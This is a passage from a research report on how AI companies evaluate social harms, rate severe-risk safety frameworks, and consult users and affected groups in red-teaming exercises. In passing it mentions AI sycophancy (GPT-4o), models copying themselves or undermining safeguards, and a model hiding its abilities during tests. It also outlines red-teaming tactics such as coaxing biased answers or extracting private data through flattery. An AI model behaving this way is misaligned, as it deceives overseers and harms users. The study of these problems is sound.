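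Reuel and colleagues list privacy and labour among the harms that lack reliable evaluation methods. This seems partly right for privacy. Researchers can test whether a model repeats personal information from its training data, and outsiders had published 162 privacy results, but a company can't show that no prompt will ever extract someone's address. The case for labour is weaker. The psychological effect of reading violent material all day is hard to measure, but a company can easily count the workers who do this and state their pay and the countries they work in, although it may have to ask its contractors for the information. Published standards for fair treatment of such workers exist, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute.

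The interviews also help explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. A company employee said it is easier to measure once the evaluator has settled on a particular culture. An academic thought companies focused on toxic language because it could damage their reputation and already had a place in corporate risk management, while bias and unequal performance were less of a threat. Another employee said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption or affect business results, "or if regulation forces us". These reasons favor testing for harms that embarrass the company, and harms to people who never see the product are less likely to embarrass it.

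The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A company that lacks a method needs researchers to develop one, though an interviewee at a nonprofit said her organisation didn't have the staff to do that. More research won't help if a company already has the figures and prefers not to publish them.

Outsiders cannot fill the gap when only developers hold the facts. These facts include the sources of training data, how much computing power a company used, what it cost, and how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for which tasks. Outsiders can estimate some costs from public information, but they need a few disclosures to start from. They had no information to work with on labour, and the search found no third-party results on it. The search also found no evaluation of the environmental impact of Anthropic's models, either in the company's nine release reports or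 in any third-party source in the study.

Publishing results late only partly makes up for omitting them at release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model's release, and environmental figures for Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 came out six to eighteen months after release. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

### Severe risks in safety frameworks

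The seven kinds of social impact don't include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Companies address these risks in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI produced the most detailed rating of these frameworks. They gave the 12 companies overall scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These percentages measure how close companies come to an ideal, and there is no natural pass mark. The raters divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50% because it set a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage)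 but none for loss of control. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four of the same four risk areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes AI systems that automate AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. OpenAI still scored higher on this criterion, with 63% against Google DeepMind's 43%, because it divided the risks of autonomous AI into finer categories, such as models that copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic ones.

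Few companies explain why they leave risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but don't explain why the risks they exclude fail to meet them. Cohere says it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because the research on them is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would happen. That may be fair, but if a company excludes risks because nobody can yet measure them, its list will reflect the state of testing methods as much as the size of the dangers. OpenAI's requirement that staff be able to measure the ability behind a risk has a similar effect.

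Companies also say much less about how a harm would happen than about which harms they watch for. Only Meta and xAI published concrete accounts. Meta describes threat scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and xAI sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. No company estimated the probability and severity of such scenarios. Safeguards against loss of control scored lowest among the treatment scores, with a median of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

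Stelling and colleagues suspect that some of these gaps have different causes, as the gaps in social impact reporting do. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score only 39% for risk analysis, compared with 75% for governance. They suggest that companies could adopt good governance practices from banking or aviation but haven't, while methods for estimating the risk from an advanced AI system may not exist yet.

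Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so they could overrate or underrate a company. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rating covers a version of Anthropic's policy from before the rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026.

A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), gives more weight to what companies do. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Six of these cover risk assessment: tests for dangerous abilities, the effort put into drawing those abilities out, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and three kinds of outside scrutiny. Seven experts read the evidence and gave grades, choosing for themselves how to weigh the indicators. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind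 each received a C+, Meta received a D+, xAI received a D-, and the other four companies failed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded in December that more companies were evaluating severe risks, but that the range of risks was still narrow and the validity of the tests weak. In the next edition, the institute found some progress. It credited OpenAI with a broader set of tests than its rivals, and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models. But xAI had published no test data on automated AI research.

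The grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. The institute also campaigns on the subject. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". SaferAI used a different method and also found few processes for catching risks outside the familiar categories, which gives the institute's finding some support.

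A longer list of risks is also less useful if the thresholds are vague. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 defined one threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which leaves more room to argue that a model hasn't reached the threshold. The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less certain. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached a danger threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was that the overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do.

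### Comparing the ratings

The companies rank in very different orders on the three ratings. For each developer, the table shows how detailed its release reports are on social impacts, on average (Reuel and colleagues), its framework score (Stelling and colleagues), and its 2026 risk assessment grade (Future of Life Institute).

| Developer | Social impact reporting (0–3) | Safety framework (0–100%) | Risk assessment grade (A–F) |
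|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 20% | C+ |
| Meta | 1.18 | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 1.00 | 8% | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | None published | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 34% | C+ |
| Mistral | 0.32 | None published | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | 16% | D- |

Anthropic has the highest framework score but one of the lower scores for social impact reporting, while Cohere has the lowest framework score but reports more on social impacts than most. The columns measure different things at different times, so small differences mean little. But the differences in these two companies' rankings are large enough to suggest that thorough work on catastrophic risks is a poor guide to how much a company reports about bias, privacy or labour. Readers who want to know whether a company tests for safety therefore have to check each kind of harm separately.

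Some harms are on neither list. One example is the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, since flattery is not among the seven kinds of social impact and fell far below OpenAI's standard for severe harm. Another is the missing exemption in the welfare office's summaries, which a test for unequal performance would catch only if the chatbot omitted information more often for some groups than for others. Neither list includes wider effects on society, such as changes in trust or inequality, which are hard for the developer of a general-purpose model to test because it often doesn't know where customers will use it.

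A company could deal with such gaps by looking for harms it hasn't yet thought of. Stelling and colleagues checked whether 12 frameworks commit companies to doing this through open-ended red teaming or something similar. Nine scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI included a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. Among current frameworks, Meta's goes furthest in planning for new risks after release. Meta's staff hold periodic workshops with experts and can add new areas of risk, with new tests for them. But Meta set up the process to look for catastrophic outcomes, so it is unlikely to find harms such as a claimant losing rent money.

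## How often do companies consult users and affected people?

Companies that consult outsiders about an AI system mostly ask the people who will use it, and rarely ask others it will affect, such as welfare claimants whose files a chatbot summarises. The evidence comes mainly from ordinary AI companies. Researchers know much less about the few frontier developers, which build the most capable models.

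### What practitioners report

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Each person answered most of the survey about one system they had worked on, so the answers describe real projects rather than ideas of good practice. The counts in the last column below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Group | Practitioners who expected the system to affect this group | Practitioners who involved this group | Practitioners who expected an effect and involved the group |
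|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 75% | 58% | 60 of 97 |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% | 6 of 42 |
| The general public | 28% | 4% | 3 of 37 |

Kallina and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often practitioners involved a group between those who expected an effect on it and those who didn't. They conclude that involvement doesn't depend on whether a system affects people, but the numbers are too small to support that. Three of the 37 practitioners who expected an effect on the public involved it, compared with two of the other 93. With only five cases of involvement, a test could easily miss a real difference, though the finding that involvement is rare is better supported.

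The reasons for consulting were mostly commercial. Asked for their reasons, 58% of practitioners chose understanding stakeholders' needs, 48% chose making the system easier to use and 41% chose meeting customers' expectations. Only 28% chose meeting legal requirements, but those who did ranked it second among their reasons. Giving affected people some control over the system was a reason for 11%. Developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and company lawyers (35%) most often decide whom to consult, while someone responsible for ethics does so less often (14%).

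Eight of the ten interviewees said that outsiders were involved mainly in the later stages. None had worked out a system's purpose with users or affected people, although three had used outsiders' views to check whether the purpose their managers had chosen was worth pursuing. For example, a caseworker who tries a finished prototype can say that a summary is hard to read, but by then it is probably too late to object to the office summarising letters about exemptions at all.

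Regulation may lead companies to involve more kinds of people, but the only clear difference Kallina and colleagues report is that practitioners in regulated industries involved company lawyers about twice as often as those elsewhere. The share who involved affected people who didn't use the system was 17% in regulated industries and 5% elsewhere, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for having made 15 such comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely.

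### How practice compares with the guidance

Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments, research institutes and campaign groups, to learn what consultation is supposed to achieve. They excluded companies' own guidance because they wanted to compare company practice with what others expect of it. They found five expected benefits and judged how far current practice could deliver each one.

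| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it (of 29) | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, but limited in scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, but limited in scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low and limited in scope |

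The benefit ratings in the last column are the researchers' own judgement, but the survey explains why they differ so much. A company has commercial reasons to understand its customers and avoid lawsuits, so it learns about some risks as a by-product of selling the system. It has much less reason to learn about risks to people who will never buy or use it. The chatbot company would probably hear that caseworkers find the summaries too long, but it might never hear about the missing exemptions.

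The sample has clear limits. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through their own online networks. Of those surveyed, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. About two thirds worked on tools for use inside their own company or a client's. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the survey attracted people interested in consultation, so ordinary practice may be even weaker. That is plausible, but the survey could also understate consultation, because a new engineer may not know whom colleagues in research or policy have spoken to.

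### Who joins a formal assessment

A company could make up for narrow product testing by consulting more widely in its formal risk assessments. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) examines how companies carry out these assessments, based on consultations with more than 60 companies through a workshop, other meetings and interviews. Berrick works for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises on data practices.

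Companies usually assigned risk assessments to product, engineering and legal staff. Some also had committees for high-risk cases, with members from security, privacy and ethics teams, and the chief executive might join the decision. Many companies contacted outsiders, mostly the suppliers of the model or software, to ask about training data and known faults. Users contributed mainly through feedback after launch. Berrick mentions civil society groups only as possible contributors when a company draws up its categories of risk. Berrick also mentions interviews with "diverse" stakeholders as a way to judge whether safeguards work, but doesn't specify who they are.

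Assessors commonly recorded who would be subject to a system's decisions and which vulnerable communities those people might belong to. But a company can list a group, such as disabled claimants, without speaking to anyone in it. Berrick doesn't say how many companies consulted affected people, and he doesn't separate companies that build models from those that only use them. His account therefore shows what companies regard as a normal assessment, and consulting affected people doesn't seem to be a standard part of it.

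### Inside AI labs

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The interviews ran from September 2022 to January 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT, so they are dated. They are also hard to apply to frontier developers, because the labs are anonymous and range from start-ups to large companies.

Most of the interviewees were already interested in public participation. Even so, they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than ones they had used, and most didn't feel able to say what their own company did. They most often mentioned asking outside specialists to comment on a product's design or usability. Groves and colleagues conclude that the labs probably made little use of participation, but acknowledge that interviewees may not have known about projects elsewhere in the company or may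 not have felt free to discuss them. Of the 47 people the researchers invited directly, 12 explicitly declined.

Some large developers have consulted the public on broader questions. Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, on a citizens' jury about decisions made by algorithms, and Meta helped set up citizens' assemblies on climate misinformation. Anthropic used an online tool called Polis to ask members of the public to propose and debate rules for how its models should behave. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described the project at a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The company trained a model on rules informed by the public, and his team thought it showed less bias, although he said outside confirmation would be valuable.

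People in these projects said what AI should do in general but were not asked to help identify the risks of a particular model before its release. Under their safety frameworks, the companies mainly consult specialists about those risks, as OpenAI does for threat models and Meta does for its workshops on new risks. That may be reasonable for biological weapons, since few members of the public know much about them, but it is unclear whom these companies ask about everyday harms.

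### Why companies don't ask more widely

The most basic obstacle is that a company usually consults people in order to sell a better product. Partnership on AI's *Stakeholder Engagement in the Context of AI*, an undated draft from a forum for companies and civil society groups, distinguishes testing a product on users from asking about its effects. A company can ask users which chatbot personality they prefer, but it needs a different conversation to learn what happens when someone comes to depend on that personality for health advice. The approval ratings that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o measured only what users preferred.

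Commercial aims can also stop a company from acting on what it hears. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw a possible conflict between their company's commercial interests and the results of consultation. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to managers, who cared only about damage to the company's reputation. He summed up their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

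Secrecy makes it harder to consult people before a release. A company can ask twenty testers to sign a confidentiality agreement, but it can hardly ask everyone at an open meeting of claimants to do so. Companies may also keep quiet about the consultation itself. One lab employee told Groves and colleagues that publishing the consultation's methods could give away intellectual property. It is unclear how often secrecy prevents consultation. It needn't always do so, because people can discuss many harms without seeing the new product. The claimants, for example, could look at summaries from a chatbot already on sale and explain which missing facts cost them money.

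Park (2025) points out in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI Means Getting Stakeholder Engagement Right* that companies have little time for consultation because they race to release products before their competitors. Trust takes longer to build than a typical release schedule allows. One of the lab employees said that a company has to "invest before you need something from people". That is difficult when recruiting starts three weeks before launch. Keeping a standing panel of caseworkers and claimants to consult for each release makes it much easier. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, similarly recommend regular conversations with outsiders over a single large assessment that soon goes out of date.

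Good consultation is expensive, and few engineers have the skills to run it. The lab employees said many of their colleagues had no background in social science or community work. Nobody was clearly responsible for participation, the companies didn't reward it, and some staff were too exhausted to find out what other teams had tried. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought making language models truthful would take priority. A start-up may be unable to afford both, but cost is a weaker excuse for the largest developers, which can and have to decide how much each is worth.

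Consultation is harder for general-purpose models because the developer often doesn't know who will use them or whom they will affect. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that AI can touch on any topic for any person anywhere. One lab gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the lab didn't find it useful. Employees who worked on specific products found it easier to get clear answers.

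A developer can deal with part of this problem by choosing a few likely uses and consulting on those. The chatbot company already has a welfare office as a customer, so it knows where to find some of the people its product will affect. It could also share the work with the office, combining its own knowledge of the model with the office's knowledge of the claimants. They would have to exchange information, though, and many of the companies Berrick consulted had trouble getting even basic facts from their model suppliers.

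Finally, the people consulted may disagree. Caseworkers might want half-page summaries, while claimants want every relevant fact included, even if that takes three pages. Park, who works at Partnership on AI, calls choosing between such demands extremely difficult, because some people will feel that the company has put others first. Consulting more people may not settle the matter, since the company may only learn more precisely how many are on each side. It still has to choose, and it can at least explain its choice. The disagreement is also useful in a risk assessment, because it shows who would be worse off with shorter summaries.

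Consultation can also create awkward disagreements inside the company. Seven of the ten practitioners interviewed by Kallina and colleagues said its results could clash with what their managers or coworkers already believed. For example, a product manager who has spent a year promoting a feature may not want to hear from the people it harms.

### Is it for show?

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultation that makes a company look responsible without giving participants any influence. Some of the evidence for it comes from practitioners. An employee of a large AI company told Groves and colleagues that managers had sent staff back to participants to "get a different answer". The employee also described how consultation could become an excuse: "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." A practitioner in the study by Kallina and colleagues also reported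 pressure to get the answers managers wanted.

Critics object that if this happens, companies have taken unpaid or poorly paid work from people in disadvantaged groups, then used their presence to defend a product that may harm them. Participants who see no result may also refuse to help another company, even a sincere one.

Defenders of the companies reply that much consultation happens in private. Allison-Hope and colleagues say that teams working on human rights, user research, content rules and online safety have spent years building relationships with outsiders and bringing what they learn back to the company. They argue that privacy helps because people speak less freely if they expect others to record the discussion and scrutinize it for years. They also worry that strict legal duties would encourage consultation that satisfies a regulator but has little to do with real decisions.

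Four of the five people who wrote that paper worked at Google, and they based their advice on professional experience rather than a count of consultations. That experience is relevant because outsiders can't see most of this work, but it can't show how often the private conversations change a product. Allison-Hope and colleagues accept part of the criticism and ask companies to be more open about how they use what they hear.

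Another reply is that a consultation can be useful even when the company's motives are mixed. The Partnership on AI draft lists public relations among companies' reasons for consulting people, along with reducing harm and improving products. A company might invite claimants mainly to get a good photograph for its annual report, then learn about the missing exemptions and fix them, which would still leave the claimants better off. Motives are also hard to observe, so it makes more sense to judge a consultation by how the company ran it and what it did with the answers.

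Critics who condemn every imperfect consultation may also do harm by discouraging conscientious staff from holding any, while less scrupulous companies continue holding them. Many of the lab employees worried about exploiting people and wanted to give participants real influence, but they often didn't think they had the time or support to do that properly. Park accepts that engagement can be harmful, but doesn't think its limits excuse companies from involving excluded communities in important decisions.

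### Signs of a real consultation

Suppose the chatbot company invites twelve claimants to a two-hour meeting. Their influence over the questions is one thing to check, since the claimant hired as a red-teamer had none. If the company asks them beforehand what worries them, and leaves half the meeting for their answers, they can raise the missing exemptions. The claimants needn't write the whole agenda, because the staff may know about risks that the claimants don't.

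It also matters whether the company changed anything after the meeting. It might add 50 files with disability exemptions to its tests, or require a person to read every such file. Its test plan from before the meeting would show whether the claimants prompted the change. Changes are an imperfect sign, because a company can make a trivial one, such as changing a button's colour, and claim to have listened. It can also change nothing for a good reason, perhaps because the claimants only confirmed what its tests already covered. One consultation without changes therefore proves little, but a company that has changed nothing after ten probably isn't using them.

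The third sign is whether the company told the participants what it did with their answers. It could send them a short list of what they had asked for, what it had changed, and what it had refused and why. They could then challenge a bad reason while there was still time to act. The list needn't name any participant or reveal much about an unreleased product, so confidentiality is a poor reason for not sending one. Writing it also takes very little work, because a company that had used the answers would already have most of it written down.

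## Do the public and affected groups find risks that insiders miss?

Companies seldom consult affected people before a release, so there is little evidence about what those people would find. The clearest test would be to give company testers and affected people the same model for the same number of hours, then count the harms that only one group found. The main studies lack a comparison group of company testers, but they can still show whether participants found a new kind of harm or judged a familiar kind differently.

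### Local knowledge in nine countries

In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and a version of Meta's Llama. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), most of the participants were specialists in language, culture or society and knew little about testing AI.

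Before the event, the participants met online to decide which biases to look for. IMDA showed them nine categories based on an American test called BBQ, and they voted on which mattered most in their own countries. The Indian participants added caste and ranked it first. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam is against the young rather than the old. The South Koreans added physical appearance, a known category that BBQ covers but IMDA had left off its list.

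Panels of AI experts may not supply this kind of knowledge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Of the 211 whose region it recorded, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. A panel with this makeup could easily overlook risks related to caste.

At the event, participants asked the models ordinary questions, in English and in their own languages. One Singaporean asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give them suitable names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. These are typical Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the participant recognised a local stereotype about each group's vices. A tester in California would probably have thought the story harmless. A single answer is weak evidence of bias, because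 a model that assigned those three names at random would match the stereotypes one time in six.

The participants flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. In an online round the following month, 308 people flagged another 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887. IMDA concludes that bias is easy to find in everyday use, partly because 86% of the accepted answers at the event took only one prompt. But participants scored three points for a success that took one prompt and one point for a success that took three, so they had good reason to look for bias that appears after a single prompt.

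IMDA also suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English. Annotators accepted 67% of the flagged answers in regional languages, compared with 49% in English. These percentages cover only flagged answers, so they don't show how often the models gave biased answers. IMDA's own staff and associates judged the English answers, while an annotator from each country judged those in its language. The models may therefore be less safe in Thai or Korean, or the local annotators may have recognised more of what the participants had noticed.

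A second exercise partly supports the first explanation. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) had over 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether AI applications leak private data. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the applications were again weaker in regional languages. Anthropic, Meta and the Canadian developer Cohere were partners in the first exercise, and IMDA planned to turn its data into reusable tests. But IMDA's report on the first exercise doesn't mention any developer adding such tests to its own tests.

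### Provoking harm and recognising it

People from an affected group could help by provoking harmful answers or by recognising them. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team at Google, tested these two skills separately. In the study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model, trying in each one to make it break a particular safety rule. In some conversations, they had to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a given gender or ethnicity. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks and outsiders carried out the rest. Members of the group then judged most of the results, and outsiders judged some for comparison.

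Group members were no better than outsiders at provoking harmful answers, but they judged the answers differently. They found hate speech in 50% of the conversations they judged, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined result is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The outsiders' overall rate is 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and neither can be the average of two rates of 41%.

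The annotators' written reasons help explain the difference. Group members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse the model if it had added a disclaimer, but also more likely to object when it failed to challenge a user's prejudice. When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third read both sets of reasons and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, whereas a simple majority vote would have hidden the minority's reasons.

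The company had fixed the rules in advance, so participants couldn't add a new kind of harm. The study therefore supports including affected people as judges, but not relying on them to think of harms. Either job can mean reading abuse about one's own group for hours. Weidinger and colleagues scheduled rest, let people opt out, and paid by time so that nobody had a reason to rush. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines the psychological harm this work can cause as well as its benefits.

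### What users complain about

Weidinger and colleagues also made a comparison that bears more directly on missed risks. They took conversations from three red-teaming projects and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly, and sorted them all into 20 topics. The projects were STAR, an earlier Anthropic project and one at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. The table shows each topic's share of the conversations, calculated from the paper's counts.

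| Topic | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The red-teamers concentrated on bias, crime and passwords, while the users' largest group of complaints concerned advice. Not every complaint involves harm, since users may flag answers that are merely useless. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents or images, which partly explains the second row. But the difference in the first row is too large to dismiss, and it appears in all three projects, although they recruited very different people. A company that gives a more varied group of testers the same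 list of harms will probably see the same gap between testers' findings and users' complaints. Users' complaints are much more likely than a search for racism or stolen passwords to reveal the missing exemption in a claimant's summary, provided that somebody notices it is missing.

### Harms missing from the usual lists

The best evidence that affected groups find new kinds of harm comes from work with disabled people. For *DisaBench* (2026), professional red-teamers and people with disabilities tested several models together and held five workshops with over 100 disabled people. The professionals already suspected from their own testing that the usual lists of harms didn't fit disability. The two groups kept a new category of harm only if they could observe it in a model's answers and disabled people considered it meaningful.

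Some of these harms required specific knowledge of disability to recognise. For example, a model may give worse answers after a user mentions a disability. An engineer who reads one of these answers may see nothing wrong, because the fault shows only in comparison with the better answer another user would have received. A model may also reinforce harmful behaviour, such as by praising someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder for checking the front door a sixth time. Most testers would take this praise for politeness.

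Because the two groups worked together, we cannot know how much the professionals would have found on their own. The comparison would have been stricter if the professionals had written their list first. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) cites work by Mun and colleagues that also found that lay people thought of varied harms for particular uses of AI, which complemented the harms experts had defined.

Some affected people already work at the company. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, cites earlier research showing that workers from marginalised groups often notice harms that others overlook. They frequently do this work as volunteers, and it rarely helps their careers. A company that says it lacks this knowledge may already have employees who could provide it but aren't paid to do so.

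### Can lay people foresee technical risks?

One objection to public involvement is that most people don't know how AI systems work, so they can't foresee how one will fail. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They surveyed 960 American adults about a fictional chatbot, using 24 scenarios that illustrated 12 types of failure. Each person read one scenario in one of two versions. The shorter version described only a use, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and people had to say what could go wrong. The longer version also described the failure.

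When people had to imagine an AI failure themselves, 27% of their answers mentioned invented facts and 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Few mentioned improper data collection, malicious use or companies not disclosing their models' limits. People mostly named faults they could see in the AI's output. Those who didn't use AI mentioned data collection more often, perhaps because it was one of their reasons for avoiding AI.

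Lay people can also misapply categories that researchers give them. In the study behind *ECHO* (2025), participants, mostly students, chose types of harm for short scenarios. Some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios without any violence, even after a preparatory lecture. Experts have trouble with such labels too. Li and colleagues asked four experts to check each of their 24 scenarios. For three scenarios, at least two experts disagreed with the researchers' explanation of what had gone wrong.

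But lay people can help identify a risk without being able to explain the failure behind it. Li and colleagues used two scenarios in which a chatbot lacks common sense. In one, it tells someone preparing a quiz that no African country begins with K. In the other, it includes a cereal containing nuts in a recipe for a user's allergic friend. People associated the first mainly with wasted time and false beliefs, and the second with bodily injury. An engineer can investigate why both errors happen, but how serious each one is depends on how somebody uses the answer, and users often know more about that than engineers do. Similarly, a claimant can't tell whether a bad scan or the model removed the exemption from a summary, but can explain why the omission matters.

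The way researchers ask also affects which risks people name. When Li and colleagues asked about AI's impact in general, people who saw negative effects mostly mentioned job losses, environmental damage and a decline in creativity or critical thinking. When given a concrete scenario, they also named physical, financial and legal harms. The scenarios may have discouraged participants from thinking about malicious users, since most scenarios put them in the position of an honest one. The sample was also unusual, because 93% of participants used generative AI.

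Developers also overlook some risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers mention in model cards, short documents published with their models, with the harms in a database of real incidents. Malicious use accounted for over 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. Privacy and security accounted for 8% of the harms and 3% of the developers' risks. Because these figures are shares, developers who write at length about one risk will seem to neglect the others, and incident databases include only reported incidents. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain the fivefold difference for malicious use. Members of the public might not fill this gap, since the people Li and colleagues surveyed also rarely mentioned malicious use.

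The objection is strongest for severe technical risks. Few members of the public could suggest how a model might hide its abilities during a test. *Reality Check* describes public red teaming as a complement to expert red teaming, which seems right. The public can contribute most when the harm depends on daily life, language or local custom.

### Asking how a model should behave

In Anthropic's Polis project, Collective Constitutional AI, and in similar projects at OpenAI, members of the public help decide how a model should answer, but they don't usually look for bad answers. Their input is about the model's behaviour rather than its risks, though the two are easy to confuse.

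Suppose the public votes for a rule that a chatbot must treat disabled users as well as anyone else. The company trains its model on the rule and reports that people approve of the result. If the model's answers still get worse when a user mentions a disability, nobody will find out unless someone sends the same questions with and without that detail. A rule can be a good starting point for such a test, but someone who knows where the rule is likely to fail still has to write the test.

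Asking people for remedies has a similar limit. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) asked lay people to read three stories about harm from generative AI in the media and list who could prevent each harm and how. The researchers used stories written by a language model because stories by people tend to mix several kinds of harm. This made the answers easier to compare, but the researchers had already chosen the harms, and the mixed stories might have been a better place to look for new ones.

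### OpenAI and the clinicians

OpenAI's 2025 work on mental health is a rare case of outside advice changing a developer's routine tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said in the system card that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. It then consulted more than 170 mental-health experts, updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, and published the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

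The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, OpenAI used detailed guides to good and bad answers in these conversations, together with expert review. It also wrote deliberately difficult test prompts, because such conversations involve only an estimated 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users. Among 100 million weekly users, that would be at least 70,000 people, but they would have little effect on an average over all users, like the ratings in the A/B test of GPT-4o.

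OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the version in use on 15 August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that followed the guidelines rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for those about suicide. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

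The clinicians don't seem to have discovered these risks. OpenAI had already tested for self-harm, and its trouble with GPT-4o in April had shown that a model could reinforce a user's anger and doubts. The clinicians helped define bad answers precisely enough for OpenAI to count them. This was valuable because, by the new standard, the August model had failed almost three quarters of the psychosis prompts. The two starting scores also suggest that a company pays more attention to a risk it has measured for years than to one it has only discussed.

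OpenAI used the experts' advice both to improve the model and to judge it, so a score of 92% mainly shows that the model learned to follow the guidelines. It doesn't show whether people in distress were better off. OpenAI could study whether they were helped by asking some of them, with proper safeguards, what they did after the conversation.

### Can professionals stand in for users?

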